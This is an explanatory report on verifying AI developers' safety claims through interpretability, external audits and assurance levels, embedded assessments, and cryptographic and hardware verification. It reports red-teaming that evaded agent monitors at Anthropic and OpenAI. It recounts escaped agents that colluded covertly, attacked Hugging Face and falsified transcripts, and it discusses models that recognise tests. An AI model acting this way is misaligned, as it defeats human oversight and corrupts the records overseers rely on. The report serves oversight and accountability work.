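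The outside checker, or another independent body, sets minimum results in advance. The probe must score at least 0.95, disabling the components must have a large enough effect, and the mechanism must be stronger after safety training than before. The checker then reproduces the evidence inside a sealed computing environment that keeps the model's weights secret. Both sides agree on a fixed amount of computing time, for example one day on a high-end chip, so that neither can keep trying until it gets the result it wants. Finally, the checker publishes the outcome, including any failure.

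A regulator would learn more from this than from a refusal rate, because knowing which mechanism produces the refusals gives her some reason to expect them in untested situations. But the pilot accepts only claims that a checker can decide on a set of test cases, which excludes the hardest ones, such as "this model has no hidden objective". The pilot could strengthen the evidence that a model refuses dangerous requests, and give researchers practice, but it would leave open the part of the audit gap that worries Seth and Sankarapu most.

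Model size is another obstacle. They think that probes and the simpler experiments with disabled components are feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For models with more than about 400 billion, running the full set of tests in the sealed environments is still too slow or costly. Comparing a model with its version from before safety training also requires the developer to reveal that earlier version, which it may want to keep from competitors.

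### Can internal evidence mislead too?

Seth and Sankarapu regard this as the strongest objection to their proposal. Models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so a single neuron helps represent several concepts, and what looks like a "refusal" signal may partly reflect something else. A probe can give consistent results while tracking something that doesn't affect the model's decisions. In some studies, sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activity into readable concepts, have done worse on practical tasks than simple probes or even random baselines. A developer could also train a model to produce the pattern a probe looks for without that pattern controlling what the model does.

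The proposed safeguard is to require three kinds of evidence, because a mistake or trick that distorts one is less likely to distort all of them. This is sensible but weaker than it looks, because the comparison before and after safety training may track the same signal that the probe found. If the probe picked the wrong signal, the comparison could accurately show that wrong signal growing. The experiments with disabled components are a better check, since they test whether part of the model affects its behaviour.

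Seth and Sankarapu also say they would change their minds if, for example, trials showed that internal evidence was no better than good behavioural tests at telling well-behaved models from skilfully deceptive ones. Such trials require deceptive models, and researchers can be sure a model is deceptive only if they made it that way themselves.

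## What can outside assessors establish, and when should they be believed?

Developers already have much of the evidence that tests of a finished model can't provide, including training records, test logs, unreleased versions of the model, and staff recollections of how decisions were made. Outside organisations can examine this evidence if the developer gives them access. A third-party assessment could therefore settle questions about conduct that published reports leave unresolved, provided that the assessors see enough evidence and have no reason to overlook problems.

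### What each kind of access adds

An assessor with only the public version of a model can prove that it does something harmful with one clear example. She learns much less if the model fails to do something. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that the safeguards around a public model can hide what it is able to do. Limits on the number of requests can also leave her with too few results for a statistically sound conclusion. By the time she finds a danger, the model is already available to the public.

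Giving outside assessors access before release solves the timing problem. If the developer also supplies a version without filters or refusals, assessors can estimate what the model would do if those safeguards failed. Reading the model's written reasoning helps them tell a refusal from a real inability. If they can see some of the model's internal numbers, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word, they can measure its abilities more precisely with the same number of tests. With full access, they can retrain the model, which may bring out an ability it didn't show when asked.

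All of this is evidence about the model. To learn how the developer behaved, an assessor needs records and accounts from staff. Test logs can show that staff ran ten evaluations and published the best four. Records of computing use can reveal a large training run that nobody mentioned. An engineer might tell her that the team filled in the release checklist after the launch.

Outside assessors also need time. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues. In a few days, assessors can run tests they have already prepared, but they can hardly design new ones to investigate unexpected results.

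### Four levels of assurance

"The auditors found no problems" can describe a three-week test or a three-year investigation. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state how confident they are, and propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for doing so. At higher levels, auditors check more for themselves. The cost estimates for the levels are rough.

| Level | Length and access | What the auditor takes on trust | Rough cost |
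|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; private access to several versions of the model and a little internal information | Nearly everything the company tells her | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some model internals, samples of test logs, computing records, staff interviews | That the parts she samples are typical, and that the company isn't actively deceiving her | $1 million or more |
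| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to every model, and authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections, several separate teams | That nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat, and that well-studied cryptography is sound | Several million dollars a year |

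Suppose a developer says it tested whether its newest model could help with cyberattacks and found little cause for concern. At AAL-1, an auditor runs her own standard tests for a few weeks and reads the company's account of its testing. She would probably notice an obvious danger, but not differences between the company's account and what its staff did. At AAL-2, she reruns a sample of the company's tests, confirms that the tested model is the one on sale, and asks staff how they decided to release it. This should expose sloppy work and selective reporting, though the company could still hide a second, more dangerous model.

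An auditor at AAL-3 follows all major training runs as they happen, so hiding a model from her would take sophisticated fraud. AAL-4 is for cases where even the risk of such fraud is intolerable, such as an agreement between the United States and China.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the peak of current practice. They thought AAL-2 would be achievable by the middle of the year, but judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They thought auditors might reach both in 2027 with heavy investment. For now, they recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as the goal for the most advanced ones.

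Several of the paper's authors work at organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and those organisations would benefit if developers bought more audits. The levels also describe what auditors should catch, not how much they actually catch. Someone could measure that by planting faults in a company's records, with its managers' consent, and counting how many the auditors find at each level.

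### Inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In 2026 a few assessors had much more access to developers than AAL-1 requires. In an embedded assessment, assessors usually work in the developer's offices and have access similar to an employee's, including to systems, staff and documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that inspectors already work on site in banks, nuclear plants and meat factories. Working on site can also be safer for the company, because its secrets don't have to leave the building.

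In March, METR researcher David Rein spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor the company's AI agents. It was the first such assessment of a frontier developer. Anthropic gave him substantial access and made staff available to answer questions. METR (2026) reported that he found several new vulnerabilities, none of which severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's published risk report on Opus 4.6. Anthropic has since fixed some of them. METR called one flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure, so remote testers would probably have missed it.

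METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a researcher who played a misbehaving AI and got past the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had also been able to read his notes and brainstorming. METR concludes that current models would find it very hard to get past the monitors. This is reassuring only as long as models have to do such planning in writing and their writing reflects what they are going to do.

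METR used the results in a wider study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave it access to internal models and unpublished information. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. That conclusion was unfavorable to the companies, which is some evidence that access hadn't made METR reluctant to criticize them.

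*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes the second assessment of a monitoring system, which ran at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. Rein and Kaufman, from METR and the safety research organisation Redwood Research, could read OpenAI's internal code, documentation and the monitors' instructions. They interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers and wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI's staff.

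METR found several ways in which agents could, in principle, have avoided or disabled OpenAI's internal monitoring. It also estimated that only about 75% to 94% of the activity of OpenAI's more powerful internal agents was eligible for monitoring, according to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* (2026). An outsider who tested only the public product could not have produced that estimate.

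METR assessed the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already changing it. OpenAI later said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR hasn't evaluated this. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026), published a week after METR's findings, says the company now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The public therefore has independent evidence of the weaknesses, but only OpenAI's own statements that they were repaired. METR could check the repairs in a second assessment, which would probably take less time than the original search.

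### Six days on the Hugging Face attack

METR and Redwood also investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped agents. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

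The investigators received around 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including their unedited reasoning, and a copy of 1.2 million entries from the message board the agents had improvised. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They couldn't query the model responsible for most of the attack, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators also couldn't search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves.

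The investigators had planned to stay for two days, working from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI then invited them back twice, and for the third visit it supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simpler search for any agent that had used the message board. The investigators revised their account substantially each time, so a report written after the first two days would have been considerably less accurate, though just as independent.

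They also tested whether the records were complete by picking 100 messages from the board at random and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. A sample of this size can't support a much stronger claim, because even if all 100 messages matched, about 3% of the board's messages could still have come from missing agents. Both sets of records came from OpenAI, so the check is better at exposing a careless omission than a coordinated one.

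Auditors normally worry that a company might alter its records, but in this case the AI agents had falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts. All the falsifications the investigators noticed were small experiments, but the investigators couldn't rule out subtler ones.

The investigators could not read everything themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents produced well over a thousand pages and made errors that went unnoticed for some time. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, where it ran about 5% of the agents. Wijk and colleagues write that they can't rule out that it lied to them. Future investigators could reduce this risk by using another company's model, if the developer allowed that model to see the transcripts.

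The investigation was also narrow. OpenAI set the period to be examined, 26 June to 13 July, although it has said that agents were using unsanctioned message boards in training from May and that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July. The agreement covered seven questions about what the agents did and why. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether the company's planned repairs were adequate.

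OpenAI published its own report on the same day. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives its length as 37 pages and that of the outside investigators' report as 91. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the outside assessment informed the company's analysis. But the investigators hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication and didn't check its claims, so their work isn't an endorsement of it.

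These assessments combined deep access with short visits and narrow subjects, so they support some claims much better than others. In three weeks, an assessor can prove that a monitoring system has a hole by demonstrating it, but can't prove that there are no others or that the rest of the company is in order.

Developers have since promised to go further. Amodei has committed to ongoing employee-like access at Anthropic, and Sam Altman has promised independent evaluators the same kind of access to OpenAI. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend that such assessments run continuously and that assessors get anything they ask for unless the developer gives a specific reason to refuse.

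### Auditors who pass everyone

Giving an assessor access is useless if she would rather not report what she sees. The best evidence on this problem comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the most polluting plants must have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year trial of a different system, which they ran with the state's pollution regulator.

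A random half of the trial's 473 plants got new rules. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers then repeated the measurements at a random sample of the plants, which the researchers called back-checks. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a common air pollutant. The back-checks put the true figure at 59%. Of every 100 plants, then, 93 passed but only 41 complied, so a pass was correct at most 44% of the time. The audits were almost worthless as evidence, because someone who assumed without an audit that a plant complied would have been right 41% of the time.

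The new rules made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. If false passes for particulates fell by the same proportion, about four in five passes for particulates would have been correct. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more truthfully at the plants under the new rules, so their honesty evidently depended on who paid them and who checked their work.

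Plants under the new rules also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the usual differences between plants. Honest evidence led them to pollute less because the regulator was likely to act on it. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

The researchers changed several things at once, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or back-checks. Back-checks also work differently in AI audits than in pollution audits. A second engineer who puts a probe in the same chimney can expect a similar number, whereas a second AI assessor can rerun a test and compare scores but may reasonably disagree with the first about whether a weakness "severely undermines" a risk report.

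### Honest auditors and rigged tests

The Gujarat reforms would not have caught Volkswagen. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of fitting diesel cars with a "defeat device", software that detected official emissions tests. It relied on signals such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers in a laboratory. The emissions controls worked fully during the test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

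An auditor whom the government had picked at random and paid well would have run the official emissions test and passed Volkswagen's diesel cars. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the gap between test and road emissions by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year, and admitted cheating only when regulators withheld approval of its 2016 diesel models.

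An AI developer could cheat in a similar way by giving auditors a more cautious version of the model than customers get, or by training the model on the auditors' questions. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors check whether the two versions' outputs have matching statistical patterns. They also suggest that the developer promise not to look at, keep or train on the test questions, and that auditors plant distinctive data among the questions so they can later check whether the developer kept its promise.

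These defences address the developer's conduct, but an AI system can also learn to recognise tests without anyone at the company intending it. An inspector with access to Volkswagen's source code and emails could have found the defeat device, because engineers had written it. A habit that a model acquires during training does not appear in code or emails. Embedded assessors are therefore well placed to catch a dishonest company, but to catch a deceptive model they also need other evidence, including how it behaves in ordinary use.

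### When checking becomes a ritual

Even an honest audit with a sound test can achieve very little. Michael Power, a professor of accounting, argued this in *The Audit Society* (1997), after watching auditing spread through British hospitals, schools and universities. Auditors can't examine everything an organisation does, so they tend to check its system for controlling itself. The organisation learns to produce the records this check requires. Everyone involved feels reassured, whether or not patients or students are better off. Power also observed that when an audit fails to prevent a scandal, people usually demand more auditing.

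An auditor might confirm that an AI developer held a safety meeting before each launch and kept minutes, without asking whether anyone at the meeting had the power to stop a launch or had ever stopped one. The company might then cite the audit in its next report, and its managers might start planning meetings so that the minutes look good.

Power's critique describes bad audits well, but it doesn't show that auditing must become a ritual. The Gujarat auditors measured chimney emissions, and pollution fell once they reported the results truthfully. Rein and his colleagues tried to beat the monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI instead of confirming that the companies had a monitoring policy. Audits are probably hardest to turn into a ritual when the auditor measures what people care about or tries to break the safeguard meant to protect it.

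### Who pays the assessors

METR and Redwood took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face attack. They used roughly $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models for the analysis, so the credits weren't income. Judged on money alone, they were more independent than Gujarat's auditors were under the old rules.

They still depended on OpenAI, which decided whether they could come, how long they could stay, and whether to invite them back. An organisation whose work is studying frontier models from the inside would suffer if developers stopped letting it in, even if it never charged them. In the discussion of the report on LessWrong, an online forum, one reader wrote that the methodology "would fail catastrophically" if the threat were more serious. Another also found the restrictions surprising, but pointed out that OpenAI had let the investigators return for more data.

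Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that many experts in frontier AI own shares in the companies, and that excluding them all might leave too few auditors. They would prohibit lead auditors from holding shares directly in the company they audit, require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs, and set waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors.

Commercial auditors would face the Gujarat problem more directly. Under Illinois's yearly audits, for example, each developer will hire its own auditor. In other industries, a common warning sign is a client that supplies more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees. An AI audit firm with five equal clients would get 20% from each, and there are few frontier developers to audit. Brundage and his co-authors cite Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors missed enormous frauds, as warnings about depending on a few large clients.

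AI governance could copy Gujarat's remedy, and central payment and repeated tests seem the better parts to start with. Developers could pay a levy into a fund run by a regulator, which would pay the auditors and have a second team repeat a random fifth of their tests. Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the developer to pay for audits at AAL-3, and wanted progress on alternatives before the end of 2026. Assigning auditors at random is harder because they need to know a company's systems well. METR's researcher needed detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems to find his least obvious flaw, and an auditor who changed company every year would have to start again each time. The regulator would also have only a handful of qualified organisations to choose from.

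### Who may publish

Under its agreement with METR and Redwood, OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report on the Hugging Face attack, except for a general description of the terms. Its feedback also led the investigators to change some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone. In return, the investigators could say whether OpenAI had removed anything important to their conclusions, and they said it had not, apart from cases noted in the text. That statement is valuable because readers can't otherwise tell whether OpenAI removed something to protect a trade secret or to avoid embarrassment.

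Charnock, Williams and colleagues want assessors to publish detailed reports at least every three months, and to keep editorial control. Developers would have a narrow right to remove sensitive information, though never because a finding was unfavourable. If the developer ignored a serious problem, the assessors would take it to the company's board, and eventually to a government body.

They also mention letting a developer withdraw before the assessors publish, a concession that could undo much of this. Suppose ten developers undergo assessments, four get bad results, and all four withdraw. The public sees six good reports, all accurate, and concludes that the industry is in excellent shape. If developers must be allowed to withdraw, assessors should at least be free to announce that an assessment began and that the developer ended it.

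### Who audits the auditors

After Enron collapsed, the US Congress created the PCAOB to supervise the auditors of public companies. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI, a non-profit organisation with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. Power might see this as a familiar response to a failure of checking, which is to add another layer of it. The back-checks in Gujarat were also an added layer, in a system that worked, and they were useful because the second team repeated the measurement. A supervisor that only reviewed the auditors' paperwork would be much less useful.

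While no such body exists, assessors have begun to regulate themselves. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum for organisations that assess AI, requires that assessors' pay not depend on the results, that they disclose conflicts of interest, and that they have enough access to assess the property in question. In September 2026 the Forum endorsed embedded assessments and set out minimum conditions for making them credible. A voluntary standard like this helps readers spot weak assessments, but developers can still refuse to be assessed rigorously.

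Readers can check some of an assessment themselves if the assessors are frank about their methods. Almost everything outsiders know about the weaknesses of the Hugging Face investigation comes from the investigators' own report. An assessment that listed no limitations would deserve less confidence.

### The White House accord

The US government has now asked for outside auditors, but its request leaves most of these questions open. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House in September 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* that the companies agreed in December on dates for carrying it out. By 31 December, each company is to hire external auditors, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal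 standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Anyone will be able to check on New Year's Day whether a company has announced an auditor, but a company could pass that check by signing a contract on 30 December for an audit of almost any depth. It will also be choosing the auditor itself, as the factories in Gujarat did. Even an AAL-1 audit takes several weeks, so a board committee that meets by the end of January may have little from the new auditor to review.

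## Can cryptography and hardware replace the developer's word?

An auditor who works inside a company still depends on the company's own records. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, for example, could only check one set of OpenAI's records against another. Cryptography and specialised hardware can make some records very hard to fake, even for the company that keeps them.

### Four tools

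A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters called a hash. Changing one number in the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly find two files with the same one. A developer can therefore publish a model's hash in March, keep the model secret, and show the model to an inspector in June. If the inspector computes the same hash, she knows she has the March model. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, call such a hash a cryptographic commitment. The hash doesn't show what the model can do or whether the developer ever used it.

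In a signed append-only log, each entry contains a hash of the previous entry, and the log's keeper signs each one. If someone alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one in the next entry. The keeper could still rewrite everything from that point on, so outsiders need their own copies of recent entries. With those copies, they can prove that the entries up to that point haven't changed since. They still have to trust that the entries were true when written and that the keeper left nothing out.

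A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a sealed part of a processor. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes it as "a small, shielded, encrypted computer inside a computer". Even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read the enclave's memory or interfere with its work. The chip signs an attestation identifying the software that the enclave is running. Anyone who relies on the attestation has to trust the chip's maker and assume that nobody has breached the enclave.

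A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip maker. It proves mathematically that a computation gave a certain result, without revealing anything else about the secret inputs. A developer could use one to show that the model with a given hash scored 92% on a public test, without revealing the model. The regulator would still have to trust the mathematics and the software that checks the proof, and find out whether the hash belongs to the right model. The main obstacle is speed. Schnabl and colleagues say that running a language model this way is orders of magnitude slower.

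### One test, step by step

Suppose a developer says that its model refuses at least 95% of requests for help with biological weapons. An evaluator has 500 secret questions that would test this, but the developer won't give her the model and she won't give the developer her questions. They could use a procedure close to the one in *Attestable Audits*:

1. The developer publishes the hash of its model in a public log.
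2. An enclave starts up with software that anyone can inspect. It generates a fresh encryption key, and the chip signs a report of the key and the software.
3. The developer and the evaluator each check this report. The developer then encrypts the model, and the evaluator encrypts her questions and scoring program, so that only the enclave can open them.
4. The enclave computes the hashes of the model and the test, runs the test, and releases a single number, 96%.
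5. The chip signs a record that ties the two hashes to the result, and the record goes into the public log.
6. The regulator checks the signature with the chip maker's public key. She also checks that the enclave ran the approved software and that the model's hash matches the one from step 1.

The regulator now knows that the model with this hash scored 96% on this test, although she has seen neither the model nor the questions. If the enclave is secure, the developer couldn't have changed the score or trained the model on the questions, and the evaluator couldn't have copied the model.

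Schnabl and colleagues built a working version on Amazon's cloud and ran three standard tests of 500 prompts each on a small Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters. Amazon's enclaves have no graphics chip, which AI models normally run on, so the team had to compress the model and run it on an ordinary processor. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a graphics chip. At those speeds, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours on the processor and 8 minutes on the graphics chip.

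The paper gives the enclave's cost as 21.7 times that of a graphics chip, but by its own prices the ratio is about 48, since 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on the graphics chip. The figure of 21.7 fits an ordinary processor without an enclave, and the enclave roughly doubles that. Even so, a test of 300,000 tokens would cost less than $20. Speed and memory are bigger problems than money for a model this small, and frontier models are far larger. The researchers expect that enclaves on graphics chips could cut the overhead to about five times.

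Compression also weakens the evidence, because the enclave can certify that the compressed model came from the original but not that the two are equally dangerous. On a test of general knowledge, the compressed model got 51.4% of the answers right and the original 58.9%, and compression caused part of the gap.

### What the signature leaves open

The signed record doesn't show that customers are using the tested model. *Attestable Audits* proposes serving customers from an enclave too. The enclave checks the model's hash before loading it, and the chip signs every reply. But the overhead would then apply to all of the developer's traffic instead of one test. Repeating some of the test questions on the public service would add less overhead but provide weaker evidence.

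The record also doesn't show that the developer published every result. Suppose the developer makes ten slightly different versions of a model, and each has a 30% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 97%, and the developer could publish that result and withhold the rest. A regulator could prevent this by requiring a published result for every enclave that starts up, and the evaluator can count how often she has supplied her questions. Neither step would reveal an unpublished test that the developer ran on its own computers with its own questions.

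Finally, the signature would be just as valid on a useless test, or on one that the model recognised and behaved better for.

### From one model to a whole country

A government that suspects a rival of secretly training a huge model has no hash to check, because the rival won't publish one. Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, therefore separate checking declared work from searching for undeclared work. An undeclared training run could take place in a data centre that inspectors know about or at an undisclosed site. Inspectors have to cover both, because a cheat will choose the one where detection is less likely.

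They propose six layers of verification, three relying on technology and three on people. The table shows how each would deal with a breach of a rule requiring states to declare every large training run.

| Layer | Undeclared run at a known data centre | Undeclared run at a hidden site | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips log all their work, so the run appears in the log | Works only if chips shut down without a licence | Commercial versions exist, but probably not secure enough against a state |
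| Network taps | Data moves between chips or out of the building that no declared job explains | No use alone, because nobody has tapped the site | Designs |
| Sensors for power and heat | The chips use more power than the declared jobs need | No use alone, for the same reason | Needs better ways to predict a job's power use |
| Whistleblowers | A member of staff may report it | The same, if the project needs enough people | Could start soon |
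| Staff interviews | Accounts may contradict each other | Builders or suppliers may give it away | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Spies or intercepted messages may reveal it | The same, even without the rival's cooperation | Already in use for other purposes |

Suppose a known data centre has 100,000 chips. Its owner declares jobs that need 80,000 of them and secretly trains a model on the rest. Power sensors should expose this, because the building would draw far more electricity than the declared jobs need. But if the sensors and calculations are accurate only to within 5%, a secret training run on 5,000 chips could go unnoticed.

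Network taps could narrow that margin. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. It would hash all the traffic and send only the hashes to the inspectors. The inspectors would later pick some hashes at random, and the owner would have to send the original data to a secure facility. Computers there would check that the data matched the hashes and that the declared jobs could have produced it.

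The arithmetic is the same as in testing a model for rare failures. With 3,200 random checks, the inspectors have a 96% chance of catching an owner who misreports one record in a thousand, however much traffic there is. If only one record in a million is false, the chance falls to 0.3%. The device would make it hard to get the results of the secret run out through the cables, but it wouldn't stop the run itself, and guards or cameras would have to stop anyone from carrying the results out on a disk.

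To detect hidden sites, the technical layers need to be combined with records of where AI chips are. Inspectors could track chips from the factory to the scrapyard and check a random sample to confirm that each is where its owner says it is. A stronger option is to build chips or servers that stop working unless their licence is renewed. This would enforce the rule as well as verify compliance, but many governments would hesitate to buy computers that someone else could switch off.

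Harack and colleagues focus on how states could check declared work without exposing it. The inspected state's data centre would produce cryptographic commitments to its data and code, through either enclaves already built into some AI chips or new network hardware. Using both in parallel would keep a flaw in one from ruining the whole scheme. The two states would also jointly build and guard a neutral data centre. The inspected state would send its encrypted data there, the other state would send its secret tests, and only the verdict would come out.

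They judge that states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. States can already verify agreements to pool resources for a shared project. The prospects are much worse for AI in weapons, where they expect only limited verification even after five years, because armies won't let rivals examine the devices closely.

### What exists today

Hashes, digital signatures and tamper-evident logs are mature and in everyday use. Companies already sell secure enclaves to protect customers' data in the cloud, and the UK AI Security Institute has used them in a pilot with Anthropic to run confidential safety tests, but these uses are much less demanding than verifying a treaty.

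*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware-related mechanisms by how close they are to use. Those available now include cloud companies' billing records, power monitoring, export controls and physical inspections. Chip registries and software that checks a chip's location could follow soon. Tamper-resistant counters of a chip's operations, proofs of how a developer trained a model, and off-switches built into chips still need research. Ansari found that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature. According to an estimate he cites, chip companies would take 18 months to four years to develop new security features, which would then take another four years to spread widely enough, so a government that ordered them today might not see them in wide use until the 2030s.

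Ansari also reports that enclaves on AI chips could cover only one chip at a time, but a frontier training run uses thousands. The one-chip limit may be out of date, because his source is older and Nvidia had already suggested that its next generation of chips would remove it.

Devices outside the chip should be quicker to build. Harack and colleagues thought some might take only several months of focused work. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months, but theirs was still a design in June 2026. Letting experts attack such devices, and then putting them on the cables of every large data centre, would take much longer than building one.

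### Broken seals

The most immediate objection is that verification could leak the secrets it is supposed to protect. An enclave helps by releasing very little, perhaps only "pass" or "fail", which leaves almost no room to smuggle out a model's weights. But this works only while the enclave stays secure, and enclaves have a poor security record. According to Baker and colleagues, a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in technologies of this kind made by Intel and its competitor AMD.

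A user who doesn't trust one manufacturer can repeat the test in enclaves from several. Someone trying to cheat would have to break all of them to fake a consistent result. However, as Schnabl and colleagues point out, every enclave holds a copy of the secrets, so breaking any one of them is enough to steal the model.

Digital signatures can weaken too. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) reports that the two companies separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether any attestation system uses them. The newer post-quantum standards are unaffected, and a log or an enclave's software can switch to those. But a chip with an outdated signature method built into its circuits may need replacing, which is a good reason to settle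 the cryptography before ordering millions of chips.

### Trusting the chip maker

Every attestation in the worked example depends on a key that the manufacturer put into the chip. A British regulator may trust Amazon or Nvidia, but China would have less reason to accept an American company's signature as proof of what American developers are doing. A back door added at the factory could also affect every chip of that type.

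The network device avoids this problem because it contains no processor that both sides must trust. Simple optical splitters copy the light in the cable, so the data centre's owner can check that the inspectors receive only the expected hashes. Each side uses its own equipment to check the other's. States could also make simple monitoring devices together in older chip factories, where they have fewer trade secrets to protect, and take random samples apart.

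Ansari argues that governance hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves traces that inspectors are likely to find. Nuclear inspectors use seals and cameras in the same way. A state with an advanced laboratory can open a chip and alter it, but altering thousands would be enormously expensive. This argument is a good answer to attacks on individual chips, but it is less convincing for a back door added at the factory, because the altered chips would all look alike.

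### Small and hidden computers

Seals and signatures don't help with a computer that inspectors don't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate how small a hidden site would have to be to escape detection. They measure size in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. A site with 10,000 of these draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks odd on a fairly small building, so satellites can usually find it. At 1,000 chips, the cooling units resemble those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

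The figure of 10,000 comes from a single analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies may do better. It also applies only if nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips can't be ruled out. Public research has traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that much of the rest can be traced, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for.

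An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, 10,000 of them would take just under ten months to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer operations than that, so a hidden site of this size could probably train a very capable model if its owners had the necessary expertise.

Koopmanschap and Barten have a partial reply. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines and memory they require, so governments could track every new chip from the factory. They would then have to search for hidden stocks only once, when the agreement began. Anyone working on a secret project could also expose it, and advanced models have involved many people. OpenAI credited 287 people with contributing to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 for Gemini. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk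 to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines one possible hiding place, but few companies know how to build data centres under water, and hiring one would add more witnesses.

Both replies will probably weaken. AI systems are taking over more of the work, so a secret project will need fewer people. As algorithms improve, developers can also reach the same capability with fewer chips, and they can increasingly spread training over many small sites connected by the ordinary internet. Governments could respond by restricting the research that produces these improvements. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check such restrictions, but ideas are much easier to hide than data centres. Verifying large training runs may therefore be more useful for gaining time to prepare defences than for permanent control.

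### Evidence before an action

Even a perfect record of a computation wouldn't show its purpose. A biologist designing a vaccine and someone preparing an attack might produce the same signed log. This limit matters most for AI agents, which can act on a purpose before anyone reads the log.

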